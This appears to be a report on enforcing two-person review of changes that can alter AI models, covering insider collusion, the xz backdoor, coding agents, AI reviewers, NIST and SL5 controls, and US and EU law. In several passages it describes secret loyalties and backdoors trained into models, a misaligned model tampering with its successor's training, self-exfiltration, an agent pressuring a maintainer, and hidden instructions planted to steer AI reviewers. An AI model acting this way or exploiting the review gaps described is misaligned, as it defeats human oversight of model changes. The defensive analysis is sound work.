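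gittuf also depends on somebody running the verification. One honest engineer who can push is enough to find and repair a violation, but if everyone ignores the warnings, the harmful filter stays on main. GitHub's own rules are still worth keeping because they can block a bad push immediately, while gittuf may detect it only when a colleague next downloads the changes.

That delay matters most for training. Suppose an engineer pushes a harmful filter at 6 p.m., a training run starts half an hour later, and the first colleague downloads the changes at 9 a.m. By then, the model has trained on the wrong data for more than 14 hours, and the team has to discard that part of the run.

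The service that starts training jobs can prevent this by running the verification first and stopping if it fails. A separate group should maintain the service and keep its own copy of the owners' keys. Otherwise, an engineer could remove the check in the same push that adds the harmful filter. If the check always works, none of the three administrators can get unreviewed code into a training run alone, which reduces the risk in the running example as much as removing their bypass would. Verifying only after training has started limits the damage but doesn't stop the harmful code from reaching the model.

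Verification also can't establish whether an approval was justified. If a colleague approves the harmful filter because she is careless, has taken a bribe or is under the same pressure as its author, both signatures are still valid and gittuf accepts the change.

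## When the author and the approver are not independent

An approval protects a model only if the approver might have refused. The author and the approver have to be different people, each with a login that the other can't use, and the approver has to be able to refuse without suffering for it. The two also need to be unlikely to make the same mistake, because an approver who overlooks whatever the author overlooked adds nothing. A code host can check very little of this, because it compares the names of two accounts and has no record of who manages whom or who owes whom a favour.

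### One person with two accounts

GitHub stops an account from approving its own pull request, but a person with two accounts that can write to the repository can open a pull request from one and approve it from the other. The roles suggested for the team of 20 allow this. Each of the three repository administrators has an everyday account and a separate administrative one, both with write access, and could use the administrative account to approve their own pull request during an hour of administrative access.

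A ruleset can close the gap by requiring an approval from a named GitHub team that contains only the 20 everyday accounts. Someone outside the 20 should manage that team's membership and compare it with the staff directory, so that each person appears once.

Extra accounts also accumulate by accident, for example when a contractor joins the staff and keeps the old login. Slides by the Software Engineering Institute (2011), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, list backdoor accounts, shared accounts and other employees' accounts among the ways insiders got in. They describe the typical saboteur of computer systems as a former employee who held a technical job and connects remotely outside working hours. A company can remove much of this opportunity by closing every account on the day its owner leaves and blocking shared logins from writing to the repository.

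### Colleagues who collude

Most insiders who end up in court seem to have acted without a colleague's help. The Software Engineering Institute's CERT division collects insider cases, and the institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) counts how many of the insiders had partners.

| Whom the insider worked with | Number of insiders |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 683 |
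| Outsiders only | 171 |
| Other insiders only | 61 |
| Both insiders and outsiders | 67 |
| Unknown | 123 |

Excluding the unknown cases, 128 of 982 insiders (13%) had help from a colleague. For sabotage, the category closest to tampering with a model, the 2011 slides list collusion as "None". Because that is a one-word summary, it probably means collusion was unusual rather than absent.

A rule that takes two insiders to defeat would therefore have hindered most of these people. But the 13% is a poor estimate of how many would collude under such a rule, since many of them could presumably commit the crime alone and had no reason to look for a partner. The collection also covers only American cases with public information, mostly from federal criminal courts, so it omits colleagues who approved each other's work and were never caught.

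Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders (14%). A recruiter who already controls one engineer may look for a second when the first can't do the job alone, and the same money or threat may work on both.

Picking reviewers at random makes an accomplice less useful and favouritism visible. An engineer with 100 pull requests a year should get about five approvals from each of her 19 colleagues. If one colleague approved 40 of them, somebody should ask why, though the reason may be that only the two of them understand the data filter.

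Some companies let authors choose their reviewers instead. Stark, writing for the software company Ona, reports that Ona stopped assigning reviewers automatically because nobody acted on the notifications, and told authors to choose their own. That probably gets reviews done faster, but it also lets a dishonest author choose an accomplice. A team could let authors choose reviewers for ordinary code and have the host assign them for any change that affects the model.

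### When the author outranks the approver

Suppose the head of the team changes the data filter and asks the newest engineer to approve the change before that night's training run. The engineer doesn't understand one of the conditions, but he has to either approve the change or hold up a run his manager wants. Nobody has threatened him, and if he approves, the record will show two people with separate logins.

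If a junior reviewer would approve anything his manager wrote, the manager can alter the model alone. In the running example, she would join the three administrators who can bypass review, and the yearly risk would rise from 4.9% to 5.2%. The increase is small because it comes from only one person, but every other manager with an obedient junior reviewer would add to the risk.

Choosing a reviewer at random only partly prevents a manager's changes from being approved by someone who reports to her. If five of her 19 colleagues do, the repository host would pick one of them 26% of the time. The reviewer pool for her changes should exclude everyone whose pay or promotion she decides. In a small company that may leave nobody, and a peer from another department may then be a better reviewer than a subordinate, despite knowing less about the code.

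Reviewers also have to be able to refuse easily. If they can send a change to a second reviewer without giving a reason, they don't have to accuse anyone. Managers can help by praising reviewers who hold up their changes, but a rule is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a manager's mood. If the repository host requires two approvals for changes written by managers, a junior engineer can truthfully say that his approval alone wouldn't be enough.

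### Executives who control the controls

An executive may not need an approval at all. Banerjee and Aarne argue that executives need particular scrutiny because they can override security rules and may also influence the internal reviews that are supposed to examine them. They expect executives to be more tempted to abuse their position if a company's models suddenly become much more capable, because whoever controls such a model could use it to shape politics or public opinion. An executive might have the model trained to serve one person without telling anybody, which Banerjee and Aarne call a secret loyalty.

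*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, also names company executives among the people whom a secretly loyal model might serve. According to the paper, researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and tests that check only a model's answers miss them. The paper also reports that a deployed model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behaviour alone doesn't show that anyone at the company asked for it.

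Nobody appears to have caught an AI executive planting a secret loyalty in a model, so the argument rests on the opportunity executives have to do it and on cases from other industries. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as cases of concentrated power without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest comparison, because its cars ran software that cheated in emissions tests. It also shows that involving several people does not always prevent fraud, since building the software into millions of cars needed the cooperation or silence of several employees.

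Banerjee and Aarne's technical remedies include approval by several parties before deployment, tamper-proof logs, and stronger programmes against insider threats. These constrain an executive only if the people who run them can refuse her. If she can replace an approver with a friend, the approval requirement depends on her restraint. A company could have its board appoint one of the approvers, require the board's consent to remove that person, and delay any change to the list of approvers by a few days. An outside firm could hold a copy of the logs and report directly to the board.

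Banerjee and Aarne would also have developers test the model at every checkpoint, by checking its answers and examining its weights. Sending the results to people outside the executive's control would make a late change harder to hide. But they doubt that tests of a model's answers would reveal a backdoor or a secret loyalty. Control over who can change the model therefore matters most at the top of a company, where it is also hardest to enforce.

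### How one contributor came to control xz

The backdoor in xz depended on the attacker's patience and one tired maintainer. xz is a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. By 2021, a volunteer named Lasse Collin had maintained it largely alone for more than a decade. That October, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch to the project's mailing list. More patches followed, and Collin began accepting them in early 2022.

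That spring, people using the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the mailing list that patches were going unanswered and the project needed a new maintainer. Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, reminded them that xz was an unpaid hobby, and said Tan might take on a bigger role. Three weeks later he called Tan practically a co-maintainer. Kumar and Ens left almost no other trace online, so many people suspect that whoever ran Tan's account invented them to pressure Collin.

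Tan was merging changes directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. That same month, Tan became a contact for Google's service that tests open-source software for bugs. In July, Tan got that service to switch off a feature that the backdoor would later use. Most of Tan's work over these two years was useful, ordinary maintenance.

On 23 February 2024, Tan added binary files that were supposedly samples for testing the decompressor but contained hidden code. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0, which included a script, missing from Git, that extracted the code and built it into the library. Some versions of Linux load that library into the remote login service. On those machines, the holder of a particular private key could have run commands without a valid login. Tan released a revised version in March, after the first caused errors in other people's tests.

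Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident. He noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoored versions had reached mainly test and development editions of Linux, and few of the stable editions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was.

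By the end, Tan could write a change, merge it and publish the release without anyone else's approval. Collin still had access, but no rule required Tan to ask him.

| Control | What it would have changed | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| A second trusted person approves every change | Collin would have had to agree to the test files | He trusted Tan, and nobody can read a binary file in a pull request |
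| A shared pipeline builds every release from Git | The extra script would not have been in the release | Tan could have put the script in Git, where more people might have read it |
| A readable program generates the test files | Reviewers could have seen what each file was for | Somebody still has to read the program |
| The project checks who its maintainers are | One group would have found it harder to play several people | A government can supply a real person with a clean record |
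| Paid help for the maintainer | Collin would have had less reason to rely on a stranger | A paid helper can be dishonest too |

Building releases from Git would probably have helped most, because it wouldn't have depended on anyone suspecting Tan. Commit signatures and two-factor logins would have done almost nothing, since the account and the key used to sign the releases were both Tan's own. A two-party rule would have helped only if the second reviewer was a real person, because a group that could invent Kumar and Ens could also have invented a reviewer, given another year or two.

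A company pays its staff and checks their identities, so an exact repeat is less likely there. But access can grow in the same way. An engineer gets permission to merge one year, to run the release job the next and to manage test data after that, each time for a good reason. The team should therefore recheck who holds which combination of permissions whenever it grants a new one.

Pressure on maintainers can now come from AI agents as well as people. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had pressed a maintainer to accept its code, and that the maintainer refused.

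### When an agent writes the change

When AI agents write code, the question of whether one person controls both the writing and the approval of a change comes up every day. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. An engineer who directs an agent chooses the task, gives the instructions and decides when the result is good enough. If she then approves the agent's pull request, the host may show two accounts even though one person controlled both steps.

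In a repository that requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count a person's approval of a pull request they asked its coding agent, Copilot, to create. Another reviewer has to approve the change before anyone can merge it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. The build pipeline's jobs also don't run on Copilot's changes until a person allows it, because those jobs may have access to credentials. A team can turn off this restriction on pipeline jobs, but an AI developer probably shouldn't.

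GitLab reaches a similar result by recording the engineer who set an agent to work as the author of the merge request. It does this so that she can't approve the request, which she could do if the agent were the author. GitLab's *Composite Identity* describes a combined login for the agent and the engineer. The agent can reach something only if both of them have access to it, so she can't use an agent with broader access to get around her own limits.

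It also names her as the person who recorded the commits that the agent pushes from Git's command line. That matters on projects where the team has turned on a setting that stops people from approving changes to which they have contributed commits. The audit log shows the agent as acting on her behalf.

The protection doesn't extend to agents that start on their own, for example on a schedule, because GitLab records the agent's account as both the author and the committer. An engineer who wrote the agent's standing instructions could apparently approve the resulting change, since she isn't listed as either. Other companies' agents on GitHub may leave the same gap if they open pull requests from their own accounts, because GitHub's special rule concerns Copilot. A team can close the gap by recording a responsible person for every agent and having the pipeline refuse that person's approval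 of the agent's changes.

The table counts the people who have agreed to a change under each arrangement.

| Who writes the change | Who approves it | People who have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer | A colleague | 2 |
| An agent that the engineer directs | The same engineer | 1 |
| An agent that the engineer directs | A colleague | 2 if the engineer has read the result, otherwise 1 |
| An agent that starts on a schedule | An engineer | 1 |
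| An engineer | An AI reviewer | 1 |
| An agent that the engineer directs | An AI reviewer | 1 at most |

The third row is the easiest to misjudge. GitHub requires approval from somebody other than the requester, but it doesn't ensure that the requester has read the code. She may assume that her colleague will check it, while he assumes that she already has. Requiring two approvals from other people for an agent's changes to the data filter would remove the doubt. Having the requester state in the pull request that she has read every line and can explain it would take less work.

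### Why SLSA's trusted persons are human

SLSA's two-party rule requires trusted persons to be human, so neither the agent nor an AI reviewer counts as one of the two. SLSA doesn't explain this requirement, but the rule's purpose, to stop any single person from changing software in a way that subverts the organisation's intent, suggests a reason. Counting an agent would defeat that purpose, because an engineer who can write its instructions, run it ten times and keep the answer she likes hasn't consulted anyone else.

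A human approver also risks dismissal or prosecution, and she can explain to an investigator why she agreed. An agent can produce an explanation, but that doesn't make it accountable for the decision.

SLSA's exemption for trusted robots, whose identity and code no single person can influence, suits a program that only raises a library's version number. If changing the program takes two people, two people have in effect agreed to everything it will do.

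An AI agent fits the definition much less well. Its code may be protected by review, but its behaviour depends on the request that one engineer typed a minute ago. SLSA's wording covers code and identity, so a company could argue that such an agent qualifies, but that reading would defeat the purpose of the rule. A sensible test for an exemption would include everything that steers the agent: the model, the standing instructions, the tools it can use and the text it reads. If one person can change any of these and so decide what enters main, the agent's changes need a human reviewer.

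Since version 18.2, GitLab has let customers exempt service accounts and access tokens from its approval policies, according to GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies*. The feature is meant for automation such as version updates. Anyone who can read an exempt token may gain its exemption, so a team should keep the token where only the automated job can use it and replace it often.

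### What AI reviewers add

The human reviewers in the earlier experiments mostly missed what nobody had told them to look for. AI reviewers have the great advantage that they can read every change, at any hour, with the same list of questions. Adding one alongside a human reviewer can do little harm unless the human becomes less careful. It is much less clear whether an AI reviewer can replace the human.

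The best case for replacing human review comes from Vercel, a company that hosts websites and sells AI tools. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how Vercel sorts changes to a large repository. A program built on Google's Gemini model labels each pull request as high or low risk. An agent approves the low-risk ones, and a person has to approve the rest. Under two fixed rules, a person must also approve any change to 100 or more files or to files with a code owner, whatever its label.

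Vercel merged 671 pull requests without human review during the trial and undid none of them. It undid 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people did review. Only one change caused an incident, and the program had labelled it high-risk before a human approved it. Reviewers had fewer changes to read, and the share of high-risk reviews in which they raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%.

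Human review at Vercel wasn't very demanding before the trial. More than half of approvals came without a comment, and reviewers approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes. The trial is therefore decent evidence that dropping a weak check on simple changes does little damage among honest colleagues, but it is poor evidence about insiders. The only attempts to sneak something past the program were three kinds of planted instruction in Vercel's own tests, and a sabotaged change doesn't get undone if nobody notices it.

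An insider could also exploit a gap in the labels. The program marked 92% of security changes as high-risk, so the other 8% could have gone through without a human reader if neither fixed rule applied. It labels a change low-risk when it finds no evidence of risk in the changed lines. Moving a filter threshold from 0.30 to 0.03 is that kind of change, because the harm isn't visible in those lines. Vercel's rule about code owners is the right safeguard. An AI developer that copies the scheme should name owners for every file that can alter the model before it lets a program approve any changes.

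### Shared blind spots

A reviewer built on the same model as the author may overlook the same things. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent leaves a flaw in 20% of its changes and an AI reviewer misses 20% of flaws. If the two were independent, 4% of changes would reach the main branch with a flaw. If the reviewer missed 60% of the flaws that this agent tends to leave, 12% would. A team that had tested its reviewer only on human mistakes would expect 4%.

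A model from another company is only a partly independent reviewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. The study used test questions and a task about screening job applicants, so the figure for code review may be quite different.

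Banerjee and Aarne recommend that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. Their concern is tampering, where the case for using different models is stronger because a backdoor planted in one company's model is unlikely to be in another's. They also worry about a misaligned model tampering with the training of its successor. If the same model wrote and approved the training code, the reviewer might share the author's aim as well as its blind spots. A model from a different developer is therefore worth having as a reviewer, but it doesn't replace a person.

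An AI reviewer can also make a human reviewer less independent. Every Copilot review now opens with a verdict on whether the change is ready to approve. A colleague who reads that verdict first may check the change less carefully, so that the human approval only repeats Copilot's opinion. Copilot reviews a pull request only when asked, unless someone has set it to run automatically, so a team can request its review after the human one.

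### Who steers the reviewer

The text an AI reviewer reads may include instructions that the author wrote to influence it. Phamous and colleagues describe a campaign that used invisible characters to hide instructions for AI tools in more than 150 repositories. Vercel removes such characters before its AI reviewer reads the text. It also limits the reviewer to two answers and gives it no tools, so a successful trick can do no more than get one change approved. Vercel never automatically approves changes from unfamiliar authors.

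An insider is a familiar author, so that last protection doesn't apply. Phamous and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the other protections, citing research in which attackers got past 12 published defences against planted instructions, with success rates between 71% and 100%.

GitHub openly gives a change's author some influence over its own reviewer, Copilot. In 2025 GitHub still described the pull request as a promise that "nothing ships until a person is willing to own it". Copilot's approvals, introduced in September 2026, depart from that promise, though GitHub cancels them when new commits arrive. Days before introducing them, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. GitHub doesn't appear to have said whether Copilot's approval can count when Copilot wrote the change. A team should assume that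 it might, and test this before turning the feature on.

Three details in the documentation matter for insider risk, and each has a remedy:

- **Instructions.** Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch under review, according to GitHub, so that people can try out new ones. An author can therefore change what the reviewer looks for in the same pull request. The instruction files need a human owner.
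- **Depth.** Whoever requests the review can choose a lighter one, and that choice takes priority over the repository's setting. The review states which level it used, so a pipeline job can reject the light version for sensitive files.
- **Coverage.** Copilot skips some files, including those that list the outside software a project depends on. A person has to read these.

Repository administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. Limiting Copilot to documentation would save the team of 20 some time while still requiring two people for any change that can alter the model. GitHub advises customers to add a human review.

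Whoever can edit an AI reviewer's prompt can decide what it lets through. Stark reports that at Ona, a named executive must approve any change to the reviewer's prompt or criteria, and replacing the underlying model counts as a change of policy. The second part is easy to forget because a new model can judge the same code differently without any file in the repository changing. Copilot's customers can't control model changes this way because GitHub picks the models and doesn't let them switch. They can still test Copilot every month with planted flaws, as they would human reviewers, and stop letting it approve changes if it starts missing them.

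## What standards, laws and AI developers require

Neither the two American state laws on advanced AI nor the European Union's code of practice requires two people to agree to a change that can alter a model. The closest equivalent is a pair of optional controls written for government computer systems.

### NIST's controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Federal agencies must follow it, and private companies can choose to. NIST groups some of the controls into baselines, which are starting sets for systems of low, moderate or high importance.

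Control AC-5 covers separation of duties and is in the moderate and high baselines. It requires an organisation to document the duties it wants to separate and "define system access authorizations" to match, according to the text reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. The aim is to reduce "malevolent activity without collusion". Clark and Wilson similarly wanted a dishonest buyer to need help from colleagues.

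NIST adds that people who administer access should not also administer audit functions. The team of 20 could easily violate this, because its two rule managers come from the company's security group, and the people who run the audit log's storage might too. If the same people did both jobs, one of them could turn off the review rule and then tamper with the record of the change.

According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, NIST also advises organisations to consider all their systems together, because conflicts between duties can span several of them. For example, an engineer with ordinary permissions on GitHub may also be able to write to the training data store.

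AC-5 covers roles but doesn't require a second person for any particular change. A company could document its roles carefully, let every administrator bypass review, and still reasonably claim to meet it.

Dual authorisation, which NIST also calls two-person control, is stricter. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces control CM-5(4), which prohibits changes to selected parts of a system "unless two qualified individuals approve and implement such changes". Both need the expertise to judge whether the change is correct, and both are accountable for it. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. The control requires more than SLSA's two-party rule in one respect, because SLSA requires reviewers to be trusted but not to be experts. The junior engineer who approved his manager's filter without understanding it would meet SLSA's rule but not NIST's.

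Control AC-3(2) requires two people to approve privileged commands, such as deleting a repository. An older version, in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, makes an exception when protecting public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. An AI developer could use similar reasoning to let one person turn a model off.

Both dual-authorisation controls have a blank where the organisation lists the changes or commands it wants to protect. Neither control is in any of NIST's baselines, so an agency has to choose to add them even for a highly important system. A developer can therefore say it follows SP 800-53 without requiring two people to approve anything that affects its model. A customer should ask which controls the developer has adopted and how it filled in the blanks.

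If a developer filled in the blank in CM-5(4) with "branch rules", GitHub's settings alone couldn't enforce the control, because one person can edit and save a ruleset. The developer would also need a safeguard such as gittuf or accounts that take two people to open.

In 2024, NIST published SP 800-218A, its guidance on secure development for generative AI. It builds on NIST's general software guidance, which recommends protecting code from tampering and gives code-owner review and signed commits as examples. SP 800-218A extends that protection to weights and training pipelines and recommends checking the integrity of training data before use, so it covers more of a model than most of the other texts do. But organisations may "adapt, customize, and omit items as necessary", according to slides by the Printer Working Group (2024), an industry group that sets printing standards. A developer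 could therefore omit the second reviewer and still say it had used the guidance.

### RAND's levels and the SL5 standard

AI companies and their critics often describe security with a scale from the American research organisation RAND. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out how to protect a model's weights from different kinds of attacker. It defines five security levels, and Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest, as Nevo explains in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a system at SL5 "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions".

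That standard comes from a task force that works with more than 50 people from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and national security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force released version 0.1 in March 2026 and updated it in June. The standard is a voluntary overlay on SP 800-53, which means it adapts NIST's catalogue to one use. Its 43 controls are meant to help companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

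RAND's report is mainly about theft, but the SL5 standard also covers tampering. Its threat model includes the integrity of models, of AI software, and of inputs that someone could use to poison or backdoor a model. The standard also treats models that sabotage research or copy themselves out as "a distinct form of insider threat". The official definitions of an insider were written for people and leave out such models.

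The current version of the standard concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan these years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues (2026), who present the standard, add that some requirements imitate government security where private methods may fall short, and that governments may eventually have to help. Developers can still adopt a review rule now, since an administrator can turn one on in an afternoon.

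A high level on RAND's scale is weak evidence that a company could stop sabotage. Stealing a large model means moving hundreds of gigabytes or more out of a data centre, so a company can make theft much harder by limiting how fast data leaves. But someone may be able to sabotage a model by changing only one line. A company could therefore guard its weights very well against theft while an administrator acting alone can still merge a harmful filter. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that leading AI companies are at about Level 3. Even if that is right, the estimate doesn't measure how many people there can change a model without anyone checking the change.

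### The law in California, New York and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* impose very similar duties. In the EU, the AI Act sets the binding rules, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers developers one way to comply with them. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.)

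| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes, from January 2027 | No, though the AI Act is |
| Who is covered? | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of the most capable models, if they sign |
| Does it cover theft by insiders? | Yes, of unreleased weights | Yes, of unreleased weights | Yes |
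| Does it cover changes by insiders? | Yes, to unreleased weights | Yes, to unreleased weights | Partly, mostly through checks on training data |
| Does it require two people for a change? | No | No | No |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None of its own |

Both state laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The framework has to cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", which includes tampering and theft by insiders. New York's law requires the developer to describe this "in detail", a phrase that California's law doesn't include. Neither law sets a minimum standard of protection, so a developer with weak practices can comply by describing them accurately and following them.

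The wording covers weights but not the other things that determine how a model behaves. Swapping a checkpoint plainly counts as modifying the weights. A harmful data filter is harder to classify, because the training run that changes the weights is authorised. The unapproved edits to Grok's system prompt would probably fall outside the clause, since a prompt isn't a weight. Neither law defines "unreleased", so it is unclear whether the word includes a model that the public can use but not download. A developer that wants to follow the purpose of these laws should cover the whole route from code to deployed model in its framework.

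The duty to report incidents is even narrower, because an unauthorised change to the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovered a sabotaged checkpoint before release would not normally have to report it, although other companies could learn a lot from the case. California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, but both require notice within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

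The fines are small, since one million dollars is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue that brings a developer under these laws. The ban on materially false statements about compliance may matter more. If a developer publicly promises that two people approve every change to its training code, but an administrator routinely bypasses the rule, the state's attorney general can sue. The risk of a lawsuit gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the promise vague. Developers may also redact details to protect their security, so the public may not see the part about insiders.

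New York's financial regulator could make the state's requirement more precise. The final amendments, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, give the regulator broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could, for example, ask each developer how many people can change its weights acting alone.

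California's law also helps when the suspected insider is an executive. Large developers must give certain employees a way to report dangers and violations anonymously. Officers and directors see the reports every quarter, but the company does not have to show a report to an officer or director accused in it. The law's whistleblower protection covers employees whose jobs involve dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only reviewed a suspicious filter may not qualify. In that case, she would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

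The EU code contains more specific measures, but it is voluntary, according to a statement by the experts who led the drafting of its security chapter, published on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Developers may comply with the AI Act in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

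The code's main security commitment concerns "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". Tampering isn't on that list, but an appendix on insider threats does include it. Developers who sign agree to:

- check the backgrounds of staff and contractors who may get access to unreleased weights, or to the systems that control that access;
- train staff to recognise and report insider threats;
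- isolate models so that they can't copy themselves out;
- check training data "for indications of tampering".

Only the last of these directly targets sabotage, and the Phantom Transfer experiments suggest it may be the hardest to do well. The code allows a developer to substitute another measure that achieves the same objective, such as tighter control over who can write to the data. It also requires developers to limit who can access the weights, recheck the access list at least every six months, and periodically test the integrity of their personnel.

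The security commitment ends when a developer publishes a model's weights for download. This makes more sense for theft than for tampering, because nobody needs to steal a public file, but someone with write access to the hosting site could still replace it.

The code requires separation of duties only among executives. To meet the code's requirement on responsibilities, a large developer can, among other steps, give at least one executive the job of monitoring risk. That executive "must not also be responsible for" research, product development or other business that may create the risk. This applies the same principle as keeping rule managers out of the repository, but it covers decisions about the company's risks and leaves branch rules to the developer.

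### What developers have promised

Twelve companies had published policies on the risks of their most advanced models by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The security sections of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies concentrate on preventing theft of the model weights.

Anthropic has been the most explicit about two-person control and about which insiders it didn't plan for. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), it listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among its controls. This limits who can copy or replace the weights directly, but it doesn't require two people to agree to a change in the training code. Anthropic also mentioned stronger change management but didn't say how many people had to approve a change.

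The version of Anthropic's policy in force that month did not require Level 3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request lasting access to systems that process the weights. These are the people this kind of protection most needs to constrain, and they would include the three administrators in the team of 20. The policy apparently treated the staff of outside data centres as suppliers, with separate requirements, rather than as insiders.

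Anthropic replaced that policy with a complete rewrite, version 3.0, in February 2026, so the exclusion shows only what the company promised in 2025. With the new version, it announced a goal of keeping central records of its critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Such a search wouldn't prevent a harmful change, but it could help afterwards, provided the people under suspicion can't edit the records or the search tool.

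OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also date from 2025, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025). OpenAI's April version calls for changes to production systems to be authorised, tested and approved, and for regular outside security audits. The requirement for changes is more relevant to sabotage than a rule about weights, but it could allow a manager to approve their own change. Google DeepMind's September version matches its security recommendations, which concern stolen weights, to RAND's levels. Binary Authorization for Borg, Google's deployment check for ordinary software, is better evidence of how the company handles unreviewed changes than anything in that framework, but it doesn't establish that Google protects its AI models in the same way.

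All these documents describe what a company intends or says it has done. To show that a review rule works, a company would need records of code changes, checked by somebody who doesn't report to the people who made the changes. No AI developer appears to publish how much of the code that can affect its models is under enforced two-party review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published figures for how much of their code AI writes, so a figure for review shouldn't be much harder to produce.

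The figure would need a careful definition, because a company could truthfully report that two people had approved 99% of its pull requests while leaving out direct pushes, edits to live prompts and files added to a dataset. The company should count every change that reached a model by any route, then report the share for which two different people agreed to the final version. It should also publish the number of people who could have skipped the rule, whether or not they did.

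An auditor who only samples the records could easily miss unreviewed changes. Suppose a company made 5,000 relevant changes in six months and 100 of them skipped review. A random sample of 25 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 100 (1 − 0.98²⁵). If an insider had made the only unreviewed change, the sample would have a 0.5% chance of including it. A program can compare the author and approver of all 5,000 changes in minutes, leaving the auditor time to investigate exceptions and check whether the records are complete.
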